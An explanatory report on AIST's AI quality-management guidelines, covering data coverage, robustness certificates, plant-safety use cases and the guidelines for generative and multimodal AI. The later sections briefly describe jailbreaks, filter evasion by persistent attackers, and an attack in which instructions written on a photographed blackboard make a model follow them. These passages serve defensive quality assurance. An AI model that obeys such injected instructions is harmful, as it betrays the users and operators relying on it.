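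Pairwise coverage needs fewer tests, but it can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. Suppose that the component misses people only when they are crouching, in dim light and in dark clothes. A pairwise test set will include someone crouching in dim light and someone crouching in dark clothes, but it may never include all three conditions in one picture. Covering triples would catch this failure, but there are 7,680 triples to cover instead of 720 pairs. Level 3 therefore calls for developers to choose the strictness of the standard according to the risk.

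A coverage standard applies only to the attributes a team has listed. If the warehouse has a polished floor and the team forgot about reflections, its data can fully meet the standard and still lack the dangerous case. AIST recommends brainstorming with users, studying similar systems and starting from existing lists, such as a NASA list of 26 generic hazards. It accepts that the completeness of the resulting list can't be measured numerically and that only experts can judge it.

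The developers must also separate impossible combinations from rare ones. AIST's example is snow in Tokyo, which a team may exclude in summer but not in spring. Without a record of this decision, a reviewer who finds no snowy pictures can't tell whether the team ruled them out or forgot them.

Another difficulty is collecting enough examples of rare events. In AIST's hypothetical case, developers want 100 examples of an event that occurs once in a million samples. If they collect data without selecting for the event, they need about 100 / 0.000001 = 100 million samples. A camera on the cart that saved one picture a second would have to run day and night for more than three years, and someone would then have to find the 100 pictures that show the event.

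Developers can instead stage the event or deliberately collect examples of it, which makes it far more common in the data than in the warehouse. That conflicts with uniformity (B-2), the requirement that data reflect how often things really happen. AIST handles this by setting separate B-2 requirements for safety, where the team plans the amount of data for each risky case, and for performance and fairness, where it compares the data with real frequencies. If the team can't get enough examples, AIST allows it to loosen the coverage standard, provided it records what tests of the whole system must check instead. For the cart, this could mean a trial with a dummy lying in the aisle.

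### What a stability proof covers

The one-step reduction matters most for C-2, stability. At AISL 0.2, the developers test the component on slightly altered versions of their data and record the results. At AISL 1, AIST requires them to "formally guarantee a certain level of stability" for inputs outside the datasets and names certified robustness as a candidate method.

A single artificial neuron is enough to show how such a certificate works. Let the neuron receive the brightness of two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and compute the score

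*s* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 0.5.

It reports a person if the score is positive. For a picture with *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.3, the score is 1.6 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the answer is "person".

If each pixel can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, the score is lowest when *x*₁ is at its minimum of 0.7 and *x*₂ is at its maximum of 0.4, which gives 1.4 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. It is highest when *x*₁ is 0.9 and *x*₂ is 0.2, which gives 1.7. These two calculations show that all of the infinitely many altered pictures in this range score between 0.7 and 1.7, so the answer is always "person".

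The same reasoning gives the largest pixel change for which the guarantee holds. If the pixels may change by up to *ε*, the lowest score is 1.2 − (2 + 3)*ε*, which reaches zero at *ε* = 0.24. AIST calls this distance the maximum safe radius. At *ε* = 0.3 the guarantee fails, because pixel values of 0.5 and 0.6 give a score of −0.3 and the answer "no person".

If the developers test the neuron in this example instead, they can easily miss its wrong answers. Within the range of ±0.3, the alterations that cause wrong answers occupy one corner, about one forty-eighth of the area. If a tester tries 20 random alterations, the chance that all of them miss that corner is (47/48)²⁰, or about 66%. Real pictures have many thousands of pixels, and the regions that produce wrong answers can be far smaller. Testers therefore also use methods that search for adversarial examples, which AIST recommends at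 Level 2, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

Larger networks make the calculation harder. Suppose two neurons in one layer both output the same value *x*, which is between 1 and 2, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic doesn't track that the two values are the same, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. Over many layers these ranges can become too wide to be useful, even when the network is stable. A failure to certify a picture therefore doesn't show that an adversarial example exists.

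Exact methods avoid this by using a solver that analyzes the neurons jointly, but AIST notes that the computation required restricts them to small networks. Reluplex, an early solver from 2017, worked on networks with about 300 neurons. Approximate methods compute a radius that is guaranteed to be safe but is smaller than the true maximum. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and combines the network's answers. It can guarantee stability with high probability, though more noise also makes the answers less accurate.

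In the third edition, AIST described all of these techniques as research that developers might be able to use at Level 3 in the future, even though the requirement applies at AISL 1. By 2025, however, leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN could handle image networks with millions of parameters, at least for small pixel changes and often only if developers had trained the network for certification. Researchers have applied randomized smoothing to classifiers with hundreds of millions of parameters, which is possible because the method only requires running the network repeatedly. A camera component for a warehouse cart could be small enough for either approach, so the AISL 1 requirement looks more achievable than it did when AIST wrote it.

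Even a perfect certificate doesn't guarantee that the network's answer is right. If the network mistakes a coat rack for a person, the certificate covers that mistake too. C-1 addresses accuracy through testing, and the certificate then extends each tested answer to a small neighborhood around the tested input. A worker in an unfamiliar uniform is usually well outside any such neighborhood.

### Recording the evidence

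AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) contains worked examples of quality management under the guideline, a proposed process, and an Excel assessment sheet where a team plans its checks and records the results. The sheet reached version 1.4 within five months. AIST later published version 1.2 of the Japanese guide on the same day as the guideline's fourth edition.

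難波 (Namba), who works at both AIST and Panasonic, developed the sheet with colleagues because companies had to manage the quality of AI modules but had no established method (難波, 岡本 and colleagues, 2024, *AIモジュールの開発における安全品質管理方法*). The sheet is meant to let the parties to a project see what quality they have reached and show outsiders the evidence. For the cart, an entry under A-2 might list the ten attributes, the decision to cover pairs, and the combinations the team excluded, with its reasons. A reviewer could then object to a particular exclusion, which is much harder if the team records only that it tested the camera "under varied conditions".

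AIST also developed Qunomon, an open-source testbed that automates part of the checking by running test programs in packages that developers can share and reuse. The user supplies a model and data, chooses tests for particular internal qualities, sets the pass marks and gets a report. This makes it easier to repeat a C-1 or C-2 test after every update. It can't do the same for A-1, which requires someone to identify the hazards.

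When one company orders a component from another, AIST's sample division of work has the customer describe the purpose, set priorities and supply the data. The developer proposes the quality levels and methods, and the customer reviews them. Because the developer usually knows more about machine learning, the customer may find it hard to challenge a level that is too low. AIST wants both sides to agree beforehand on the evidence, who approves it and which tests to leave out. It also warns developers not to train on the customer's test data, because a poor model could then pass the tests.

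AIST still uses the guideline for training. *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026) announces three rounds of a free course for practitioners in 2026, each lasting four full days with about 21 participants. The teachers include engineers from Denso, Hitachi and Fujitsu, and participants must read the guideline beforehand. AIST also expects industries to write their own versions of it. For petroleum and chemical plants, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes has issued *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). 大岩 says that AIST contributed its analysis of internal qualities to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

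### Requirements that AIST leaves open

The requirements are most detailed where the possible harm is modest. For AISL 2 to 4, the third edition mostly states that AIST will examine what to add to Level 3. Under B-3, it refers instead to additions to Level 2, presumably by mistake, since AISL 1 already requires more than that. A company whose component is assigned AISL 2 knows that Level 3 is not quite enough, but has no list of the additional requirements.

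AIST deliberately left the gap at AISL 3 and 4. It doesn't expect anyone to assign these levels directly to a learned component. If an analysis assigns one, the developers should redesign the system to depend less on that component. Since AIST considers a strict guarantee of safe behavior impractical for learned components, the conventional parts have to meet the most demanding safety requirements. This approach is sensible for a cart, which can stop, but harder to follow for a machine that can't stop safely and whose conventional parts can't detect the learned component's errors.

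Even at AISL 1, the evidence doesn't demonstrate a failure rate. SIL 1, the matching level, allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of continuous use. To show this at 95% confidence by running the cart, the company would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years for one cart. Level 3 doesn't require anywhere near that much testing. Conventional software also relies on careful development instead of such a measurement, but engineers have decades of experience with it.

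The guideline is also limited mainly to supervised learning, in which people give the network the right answer for each training example. According to the fourth edition, the approach can work for other methods if the developers can supply correct answers for at least some of the tests. For example, a machine might learn by trial and error how to operate efficiently, but its developers can still say which operations it must never perform. The fourth edition leaves out systems such as a game program that plays better than its developers, because they can't say what the right move is. AIST thinks that such systems need another approach, starting with what it means to specify their function.

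Groups A and B depend on developers examining the training data, which they may be unable to do for a bought-in model. AIST considers it difficult to assure a reused component by sampling its outputs alone, and suggests this approach mainly for uses with low quality requirements. It also notes that developers who build a product on a foundation model need facts about the training data that only the supplier knows.

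## Applying the AIST guideline in industrial plants

Japan's plant-safety authorities quickly adapted AIST's general method for refineries and chemical plants. AIST published its first edition in June 2020, and the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes published the plant version on November 17. The council consists of METI, the labor ministry and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (part of the internal affairs ministry). According to the fire agency's announcement, the three set up the council in May 2014 and usually meet about twice a year. A working group of plant operators and experts in safety and AI met from April 2020 to March 2021, when the council issued a second edition.

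The guideline is advice. The fire agency told prefectures and fire departments about the second edition in a notice of March 30, 2021, which it described as advice under Article 37 of the Fire Organization Act. The guideline doesn't relax any legal duty, so a plant that uses AI in an inspection required by law must still meet the law's requirements. If regulators ask, the plant owner has to explain whether the AI's development followed the guideline.

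### Why owners kept AI away from important equipment

Japan's plants are aging and short of safety staff, so owners have good reason to want automated inspection. In interviews for the guideline, one owner said that the company would use AI only for non-critical equipment, because nobody had sufficiently assessed AI's reliability. The owner added that such equipment might not need inspecting at all, in which case AI inspection would be of little use to the company.

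Another owner feared huge losses if a defect in the AI stopped the plant, so other departments in the company would want a thorough assessment, which was hard to provide. A third owner mentioned the "Super Certification", which lets a site choose its own inspection methods instead of the standard ones. The site must still justify its choice to the authorities, and the owner said that this made internal decisions about AI very slow. According to the ministries' summary, owners also found it difficult to explain the AI's safety to local governments and residents.

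Vendors wanted a guideline they could show customers. One said that customers would be satisfied if a guideline for assessing reliability existed. Such a guideline would benefit vendors commercially even if the assessment didn't make the AI more reliable.

The council also thinks that owners were wrong to demand 100% accuracy from the AI. They tend to do so because they aim for 100% safety, but no amount of data can make the AI 100% accurate. The council proposes designing the plant so that it stays safe when the AI is wrong.

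### What the council changed

The plant guideline keeps AIST's three layers of quality and adopts the first edition's eight internal qualities unchanged. It drops fairness because the AI is used to assess equipment, not people. It adds advice on meeting each requirement in a plant, some of it from the chapter on industrial processes in QA4AI's guideline.

The council's rules for safety levels are stricter than AIST's. In several situations where AIST's third edition assigns AISL 1 or 2 directly from its table, the council requires a full functional safety analysis. If the analysis finds that the learned component needs no SIL, the component usually gets AISL 0.2. If the analysis assigns it SIL 1, the component gets AISL 1. If the analysis assigns it SIL 2 or higher, the owner must redesign the system, because the council prohibits those levels for learned components, whereas AIST had only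 left their requirements open.

Each assessment covers one component in one plant, so a vendor that sells the same model to ten refineries needs ten assessments. A conventional program that monitors and corrects the model can lower the level by one step, as in AIST's guideline. Having two models check each other doesn't lower it, because the council considers it difficult for now to gain reliability that way. The guideline doesn't cover hardware failures, cybersecurity or the plant's own operating procedures.

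### Predicting the thickness of a pipe wall

The first of the guideline's five use cases is a system that predicts the remaining thickness of a pipe's wall. Yokogawa Electric's related example concerns the pipes at the top of a refinery's distillation column, which inevitably corrode. Many owners have workers measure the walls between once a month and once a year, depending on the risk. Corrosion can speed up between measurements, and crews also spend money inspecting and replacing pipes that don't need it yet.

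Yokogawa used two years of thickness measurements from 20 locations as training data, along with process data such as flow rate, temperature and pressure. According to the council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), one model estimates the present thickness and a second predicts what it will be in 30 days. The operator sees the estimates in real time.

When a model estimates the wall thickness of a pipe, overestimates are the hazard. If the model estimates 6 mm and the wall is really 4 mm, the crew may leave the pipe alone until it leaks. An underestimate leads the crew to make an unnecessary measurement. The guideline therefore classes overestimates under safety and underestimates under performance, and developers set a separate limit for each.

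Meeting one limit makes the other harder to meet. Suppose the model's errors follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm. Half of its thickness predictions are then too high. If the developers subtract 0.6 mm from every prediction, only about 2% are too high. But if the wall loses 0.2 mm a year, workers will start measuring three years earlier than necessary.

The council leaves it to the reader to assign a level to each use case, but it sets the premises. In this case, no other software corrects the prediction and no independent system prevents a leak. A maintenance engineer always makes the decision, using the prediction as supplementary information. The table shows the resulting level for this system and for a second use case, in which a model screens photographs of pipes.

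| Worst expected result of a wrong answer | Wall-thickness prediction | Photograph screening |
|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | Full SIL analysis | Full SIL analysis |
| Injury that needs medical attention, or damage of 10 million yen or more | AISL 0.2 | Full SIL analysis |
| Scratches, or damage below 10 million yen | AISL 0.1 | Full SIL analysis |
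| Scratches that people can easily avoid | AISL 0.1 | AISL 0.2 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

A leak of hot hydrocarbons can catch fire and kill someone, so a refinery would probably be in the top row and need the full analysis. If the analysis finds that the component needs no SIL, perhaps because regular measurements already control the risk, the component gets AISL 0.2 and the developers have to produce Level 2 evidence.

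The guideline advises developers to narrow the system to one type of corrosion first, since the type determines which cases the data must cover. They then list the relevant conditions. These are the pipe's material and contents, the flow rate, flow velocity and pressure inside it, and site conditions such as the climate and the salt in the air, which depends on the wind and the distance from the sea. The developers check that the data cover the whole range of each condition, with enough readings in every part of the range, because predictions are likely to be poor where readings are scarce.

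The developers record the results on a form that the council supplies. For each requirement, they either show how they met it or explain why it doesn't apply. For accuracy and stability, the guideline gives them only general requirements, with no advice specific to this use case. It is more specific about operation. When a crew replaces a pipe, the company should compare the pipe's actual condition with the model's prediction and look for cases that the model missed. These comparisons may be the best evidence in the record, because they come from real pipes and keep accumulating.

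The council suggests using the failure rates attached to SIL as a reference for numerical targets. At SIL 1, a safety function that the plant needs only occasionally may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed. This model is needed when a wall has become thin enough to require a measurement. By the 3/*n* rule, testing the model on 30 such cases without a miss supports a claim that it misses at most 10% of them, and 300 cases without a miss support a claim of at most 1%. Even if workers had measured all of Yokogawa's 20 locations every month, two years would give only 480 readings. Many would be repeated readings of the same pipe, and a well-maintained refinery should have few walls that thin. The council expects developers to adjust such targets during trials.

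People still do much of the work. The engineer weighs the prediction against other sensor data and decides whether to send someone to measure the wall. In Yokogawa's example, staff also continue to patrol for leaks. The High Pressure Gas Safety Act and its regulations require a measurement once a year, whether or not a plant follows the guideline. For pipes under this rule, the model therefore mainly affects the extra measurements that owners make voluntarily.

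### Screening photographs for corrosion

The second use case also concerns corroding pipes, but its level is different. Engineers normally inspect the outside of pipes by eye, and they need scaffolding to reach high ones. In the council's use case, a camera or drone photographs the pipes and a model sorts the pictures by whether they require a visual inspection. An engineer reviews only the pictures that do. If the model puts a badly corroded pipe in the other group, nobody looks at it, so the council treats the system as one without human oversight. For all but the mildest outcomes, the table then requires a full SIL analysis.

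This reasoning could also apply to the wall-thickness system. An engineer who sees a prediction of 6 mm has other sensor data but no new measurement, and so has little reason to overrule the model. If engineers respond only to predictions of thin walls, a dangerous overestimate gets as little attention as a misfiled photograph. The lower level for wall thickness is justified only if engineers also question predictions of a safe thickness. A company could check this by recording how often they order a measurement after such a prediction.

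Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC built a more cautious version for the places where pipes touch their supporting beams. The model grades each photograph A (response required), B (follow-up required) or C (no problem), while inspectors continue their usual patrols. The main danger is that a change in how someone takes the photograph causes the model to grade an A or B case as C. According to the council's summary, the companies would have to reclassify the degree of human oversight if engineers stopped checking the C photographs.

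Some systems have no safety requirement. Yokogawa set only performance goals for its model that estimates when catalysts, the materials that speed up a plant's chemical reactions, have deteriorated, so that the plant can plan a short shutdown. The council accepts having no safety requirement where independent safety systems already protect the plant and a wrong answer only makes maintenance less efficient.

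The council gives AISL 0.1 as a tentative example of the level for a system that looks for early signs of trouble, between about 20 minutes and a few days ahead. At that level, developers must thoroughly cover data from normal operation but don't have to cover data from abnormal operation. That suits a model that learns what is normal and reports departures from it, since serious faults are rare. A company can therefore meet the data requirement without knowing how many real faults the model would catch.

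### Cost, usefulness and outside checks

Yokogawa says that its wall-thickness model can detect rapid thinning and allow crews to use pipes for longer. Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC say that their model applies the same criteria everywhere, whereas human inspectors' judgments depend on their skill, and that younger inspectors can learn from its output. These are reasonable expectations, but the summaries of the systems give no error rates, savings or costs, so they don't show whether the benefits outweigh the work of the assessment. Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC also list a lighter workload among the effects, which is hard to reconcile with patrols continuing as before, since for now their model seems to add to human checks more than it replaces them.

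The council admits that the assessment process may feel complicated the first time, and companies have to repeat it for each plant. The council's slides on the guideline describe a publicly subsidized project by the engineering company JGC to predict corrosion inside pipes. In the same slides, the council says that AI will mainly support human decisions for the time being.

Under the guideline, the owner and the vendor carry out the assessment, and the published summaries mention no outside tester. The seven worked examples are therefore evidence that companies could complete the process, but not that the resulting systems are reliable. The arrangement for AI monitoring systems at self-service gas stations is stricter. Under the Petroleum Association of Japan's guideline, a third-party certification body, the Hazardous Materials Safety Techniques Association (KHK, 危険物保安技術協会), tests the system.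 KHK began testing demonstration units on July 31, 2024 (危険物保安技術協会, 2024).

### Revision and later use

The second edition came out four months after the first. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists the main additions in the second edition: an explanation of how the method relates to conventional hazard analysis, notes in the record form, answers to common questions, and the seven worked examples. According to the labor ministry's summary, use of the guideline had progressed since November 2020.

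The plant guideline seems to have had no later edition, although the council promised to keep it under review. AIST published the second edition of its own guideline in July 2021 and has since published a fourth, which has 14 internal qualities. The plant guideline still has the original eight. These don't include a separate heading for the adequacy of data, which is where AIST now puts its rules on labeling. This gap matters for corrosion photographs, because experienced inspectors can disagree about how bad a patch of rust is. The ban on SIL 2 is also based on international discussions as they stood in March 2021.

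Other bodies have continued to use the 2021 edition. In March 2022, the National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE, 2022) proposed using it to judge new safety technologies that had no field data yet. Applicants would fill in the record form as a self-check, and NITE's committee would use the completed form to review the AI's reliability. For systems with field data, NITE proposed examining the error rate in that data and where the training data came from, including what developers had substituted for rare cases they couldn't collect. NITE would generally exempt commercial AI software from evaluation because it considered the software's performance the manufacturer's responsibility.

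The nuclear industry has also borrowed the method. 河合, 小野寺 and colleagues (2024), from Mitsubishi Research Institute, Hitachi-GE, Nuclear Engineering and the University of Tokyo, drafted an approach for nuclear plants based on the guideline and worked on a different, quick method for setting the safety level. In a companion talk, 樫又, 河野 and colleagues compared the quality that petrochemical and nuclear plants demand. According to the session announcement for Fukuhara's *Development of Pipe Wall Thinning Prediction Method Using AI*, nuclear plants do not yet use AI in systems directly related to safety, such as control and protection, but increasingly use it in piping design and preventive maintenance.

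## AIST's guidelines for generative and multimodal AI

AIST's method for learned components and its plant version both start from data that the developers gather for one purpose. A company that builds a product on a large language model usually has no such data, because it buys access to a model that another company trained on a huge body of text for no particular product. AIST's committee discussed this problem in December 2023, in a short annex to the fourth edition of its guideline.

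### What foundation models broke

Of the two changes AIST describes in the annex, it sees the change in who knows how a model will be used as the more basic difficulty. The developers of a foundation model could correct a problem in it, but they can't know what people will eventually use it for. The makers of a product know the use but have no part in the model's original training, so they can't correct the problem directly. They can manage quality only from fine-tuning onward, when they train the finished model further on their own examples.

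For example, a company might build an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave. Under the older method, its developers would list the kinds of question, collect examples of each, train a model on them, and use the coverage of the data as evidence of the system's quality. A purchased model can already answer questions about leave and many other subjects, but the developers may have no way to check whether its training text included Japanese leave rules, or whether those rules were out of date.

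The output has also changed. A traffic-light recognizer can give only three answers, so its developers can consider the consequences of each. A language model writes text as rich as its training text and sometimes reproduces parts of it, including personal data, trade secrets and copyrighted work.

AIST sorts the resulting risks by whether they depend on how the model is used. Inaccurate or offensive output might not matter when experts who understand the risk use a model to help with creative work. Privacy, confidentiality and copyright problems can arise in any product, so AIST considers the model developer's own quality management important for these risks. It still holds the company that develops or provides the product primarily responsible to users.

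The guideline advises choosing models whose developers disclose enough for others to manage quality. This helps only to the extent that such models are available. When AIST wrote its next guideline in autumn 2024, there was still no standard for an "AI BOM", a bill of materials describing a model and its training data.

### A system around a bought-in model

AIST's generative AI guideline of May 2025 covers the whole product. It leaves out the training of foundation models because very few qualities matter in every use of such a model, and a model that has them may still be unfit for a given product. The guideline also leaves out deliberate misuse, since a voluntary guideline has no effect on malicious people, and treats broad social risks such as loss of control only in general terms. AIST argues that better quality management wouldn't prevent disruption of the labor market, since a system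 that fully meets its specification may be exactly the kind that causes it.

In the older method, the training data implicitly specified what the component should do. The 2025 guideline uses written requirements for this instead, as in conventional software. Developers have to draw out the functions their product needs from the model and suppress the rest, which AIST compares to a rodeo with the model as the wild horse.

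The guideline divides a typical system into seven parts: the model, the prompts, document retrieval, connections to outside services, an input filter, an output filter and the user interface. Engineers often call the filters guardrails. When an employee asks the leave assistant how many days a new father can take, the input filter looks for material the model shouldn't receive, such as a colleague's medical details. A search component finds the relevant passages in the company's rules. Another program combines them with the question and the system prompt, which contains the developers' standing instructions. The model writes an answer, and the output filter checks it before the employee sees it.

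AIST treats the system prompt, which developers write by trial and error, as a component with its own quality requirements. A loosely written prompt is hard to modify and test, so each paragraph should have one clear role. The prompt also works only in combination with a particular model, and even models from the same series can respond differently to it. Developers who change models must therefore evaluate the system again, starting with whether it meets its requirements. A company whose supplier often replaces its models will have to repeat this evaluation regularly.

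Retrieval gives developers back some control over data. Every word matters in a set of company rules, which has no distribution of cases to balance. With a collection of past cases, developers again face the conflict between including enough risky cases and matching their real frequency. The model may also have learned something that contradicts the documents, such as the leave allowance before a change in the law, in which case AIST wants the system to give priority to the retrieved document.

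General benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests based on the product's use. AIST notes that a model may respond acceptably when asked whether men or women should do the housework, but do worse when asked which of them should submit a certain business document. StereoSet, which is also on QA4AI's list for language models, tests for stereotypes its makers chose in advance. The leave assistant's developers would have to write their own questions about, say, fathers who ask for a year off.

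### What remains of the older internal qualities

The 2025 guideline lists ten quality characteristics, based mainly on SQuaRE, and developers choose the ones their product needs. The guideline doesn't assign AI safety levels. The terms "external" and "internal" now describe the software around the model. External quality belongs to the top-level component, and internal quality belongs to the parts inside it.

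AIST explicitly keeps B-1 and B-3 for fine-tuning data. For the other internal qualities, the table gives the closest equivalent work in the new guideline.

| Older internal quality | Closest equivalent for a product on a bought-in language model |
|---|---|
| A-1 and A-2: problem analysis and data design | Written requirements for the system, and a division of the task into categories when developers choose examples for a prompt |
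| B-1: coverage of datasets | Kept for fine-tuning data |
| B-2: uniformity of datasets | A choice between typical and rare cases, in fine-tuning data and in collections of past cases |
| B-3: adequacy of data | Kept for fine-tuning data, with similar checks on retrieved documents |
| C-1: correctness of the model | Tests of the whole system against its requirements |
| C-2: stability of the model | A judgment from the supplier's information, plus prompts that tolerate varied wording |
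| D-1: reliability of software | Much of the work, since most parts around the model are conventional software |
| E-1: maintaining quality in operation | Monitoring, and a new evaluation whenever the model changes |

AIST weakens C-2, the stability property, more than any other. Product developers have little control over a language model's stability, and AIST doesn't ask for anything like the older formal guarantee. It adds a weaker property called output consistency, meaning that the system's answers agree with one another when someone repeats the same question. Developers can't simply turn off the variation, because differences in hardware and arithmetic can change the output even at the setting that should always select the most likely word.

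More of AIST's older method applies to products that use a language model for classification. If the model only sorts employees' messages into "leave", "pay" and "other", the possible answers form a short list, and AIST says its older advice on designing test data applies unchanged.

### Matching words to pictures

AIST completed its multimodal guideline on March 30, 2026, and released it in May with evaluation protocols. NEDO commissioned the work in fiscal 2025 as part of a project on research and verification for AI safety. The guideline mainly covers systems that take in text and still images and produce text. These systems are harder to assess because people disagree about which parts of a picture matter and which words fit them, so a team can struggle to agree on what counts as a correct answer.

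AIST first separates what both pictures and text can express, such as objects, colors and positions, from what only one of them can. A photograph can't establish where a product was made, for example. For the shared part, AIST defines four levels of matching. One of its invented examples is an online shop where a model drafts product descriptions from photographs. Suppose a photograph shows a blue mug with its lid on, next to a white teapot.

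| Level | What the text must get right | Possible error in the mug's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which objects are present | "A bowl with a lid" |
| 2 | Which attribute belongs to which object | "A white mug", with the teapot's color |
| 3 | How the objects relate to each other | "The lid lies beside the mug" |
| 4 | An abstract judgment about the situation | "A wedding present" |

The shop mainly needs Levels 1 and 2. In AIST's design, the model first lists the visible features (a mug, blue, with a lid) and then writes a short draft from that list. It leaves blank the material and whether the mug is dishwasher-safe, and an employee fills these in before publication. If the shop has a reliable product database, the model can instead suggest such details with their source, and the employee accepts or rejects them.

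People test the drafts by marking whether the photograph supports each sentence. If the system writes 2,000 sentences from 500 photographs and 1,900 are supported, the score is 95%. Some unsupported sentences are worse than others. "Brightens your morning" is harmless, but "dishwasher-safe" could lead a customer to ruin a mug, so AIST also wants the shop to check how well the system avoids firm claims that a photograph can't establish. The shop measures editing time too and, after publication, compares the descriptions with the reasons customers give for returns and complaints.

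Corrected descriptions can serve as new training data, but AIST would remove firm statements that the photograph doesn't support, even though an employee approved the text. A model trained on "oak lid" next to a photograph of a brown lid learns to guess the material.

The levels are most useful when a buyer has to specify how much understanding a product needs. In another AIST example, a system helps inspect bridges and tunnels. A new inspector needs it to find and name cracks, which takes Levels 1 and 2. A chief engineer wants to know how several weak signs fit together, which takes Levels 2 and 3 and sometimes Level 4. People are least likely to agree on Level 4 answers, such as whether a crowd is rioting or celebrating a festival. AIST recommends using that level only when the work requires it, and otherwise breaking the judgment down into visible facts.

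The multimodal guideline returns to the older framework of external and internal qualities. But when the model was developed externally, AIST expects the system's quality to come mainly from the surrounding software. AIST has left security for the next edition. That is a serious omission for systems that process images, because the 2025 guideline already describes an attack in which someone photographs instructions written on a blackboard and the model follows them.

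### Recording who answers for what

The AI Quality Management Initiative, an AIST-based group with members from industry, works on how companies apply such guidelines. 妹尾, who has chaired it since 2024, says that companies can't use AI without taking risks, and that he wants criteria for how much assurance is enough.

One of its working groups spent a year on agreements between companies and published a quality agreement framework on March 31, 2026. Companies currently use a different agreement format with each partner. When an AI product fails, the cause may lie with whoever supplied the data, developed the model, provided the service or operated it. If these parties haven't settled their responsibilities beforehand, a dispute is likely.

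The framework consists of two documents. On the requirement sheet, the parties describe the product, the rules that apply to it, its inputs and outputs, its users and its maintenance. The answers determine what they have to agree on. If the input includes customers' personal data, for instance, they must agree on privacy. On the agreement sheet, they break each topic down into a business requirement, a functional requirement that serves it and a testable technical requirement. They also record whether they have agreed on the item and whether the product fulfills it. A separate table shows who does each task, who has final responsibility for it, and whom to consult and inform.

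One of the working group's examples is a search assistant for company rules, much like the leave assistant. The requirements and the 99% threshold in the row below come from that example, but the division of work and the test result are invented.

| Field | Entry for the leave assistant |
|---|---|
| Business requirement | Employees do not receive invented rules |
| Functional requirement | The assistant recognizes questions that the company's rules don't cover |
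| Technical requirement | It applies a standard refusal to such questions, and a program checks the output |
| Threshold | At least 99% correct refusals |
| Test | 500 questions outside the rules, written by the buyer's personnel department; 497 correct refusals |
| Who does the work | The supplier's developers build and test the function; the personnel department keeps the rules up to date |
| Who has final responsibility | The supplier's technical lead for the function; the head of personnel for the rules |
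| Agreement | Agreed |
| Fulfillment | Partly |

The result of 99.4% is above the claimed 99%, but three failures in 500 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 1.5%. To support the 99% claim, the parties would need about 775 questions with three failures, or 300 with none. The working group wants them to specify the test data and conditions, and to mark an item as fulfilled only after both sides have checked the evidence, but it doesn't say how large a test should be.

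A row like this could settle some disputes quickly. If the assistant quotes last year's allowance because nobody uploaded the new rules, the personnel department is responsible. The row is less helpful if the fault lies in the foundation model. AIST says that product developers generally cannot demand quality management from the companies that make such models. A large model supplier is therefore unlikely to sign a small customer's sheet, so the buyer and the product's supplier have to divide a risk that neither controls.

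The working group hopes that companies can reuse the completed sheets when they deal with insurers and certification bodies. It plans to try the framework on real or nearly real projects in fiscal 2026 and admits that it still has details to work out. There is no evidence yet that the sheets prevent disputes.

### Why a guardrail is weaker evidence

In the older method, testers choose data according to a design, so a reviewer of the warehouse cart can see which combinations of conditions are missing. Nobody can list every possible prompt, because AIST describes the flexibility of free text as limitless. It also considers it difficult to define strictly which prompts lead to trouble. A test of an input filter therefore covers only the prompts that someone thought of, and the share of possible prompts it covers is unknown.

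The 3/*n* rule doesn't hold against attackers, because they look for inputs unlike those in the test. In its rule-search example, the Initiative's working group accepts inappropriate output in response to fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs and fewer than 30% of hostile ones. If each hostile attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The 30% limit can help compare two versions of a filter on the same attacks, but it offers little protection against a persistent attacker.

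AIST's main technical recommendation is to combine the system prompt with input and output filters. It says that the prompt alone can't stop every jailbreak, meaning an attempt to make the model ignore its restrictions. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they miss the same requests. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests, 0.25% get past both when their errors are independent, but 5% do when the errors coincide completely. AIST doesn't give a way to estimate the overlap.

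The overlap could be large when the filters are language models. AIST considers such filters quite effective when they work well, but notes that their quality is harder to manage. Evaluation has the same problem when a language model acts as the judge, because a judge that shares the tested model's blind spots will approve its mistakes. AI 品質マネジメントイニシアティブ's *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), a casebook from another of the Initiative's working groups, suggests using a language model as a judge because people find it hard to define clear criteria for free text.

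The older evidence can also have gaps, because the cart's developers can forget a condition. But their list of conditions is still much more useful to a reviewer than a long list of blocked prompts.

AIST considers it impossible, in practice and in principle, to eliminate false statements from a language model's output, and it doesn't claim that guardrails close this gap. It also accepts that developers can't rule out socially or ethically inappropriate output. It therefore tries to limit the damage by having developers narrow the product's use, tell users its limits, run it alongside the existing process before relying on it, and pass doubtful cases to a person. Developers also record the versions of the prompt and model, the retrieved documents and the filters' decisions, so that they can trace errors later. These measures are sensible, but a buyer can't learn from them how often errors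 will occur.

Some protections don't depend on the model. If the leave assistant's search component has no access to salary files, no prompt can make it retrieve one. AIST recommends such access controls for outside tools, and a check on whether each search result may go to the model. As with the cart's laser scanner, engineers know how to specify and test an access rule. Access rules can protect secrets and restrict actions, but they can't stop the assistant from misreading the leave policy.

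### Agents

Access rules matter most for agents, which AIST defines as systems that take a goal from the user, plan the steps and call outside services to carry them out. If the leave assistant could also file applications, misreading a policy could put the wrong dates into the payroll system, rather than just producing a wrong answer that the employee might question.

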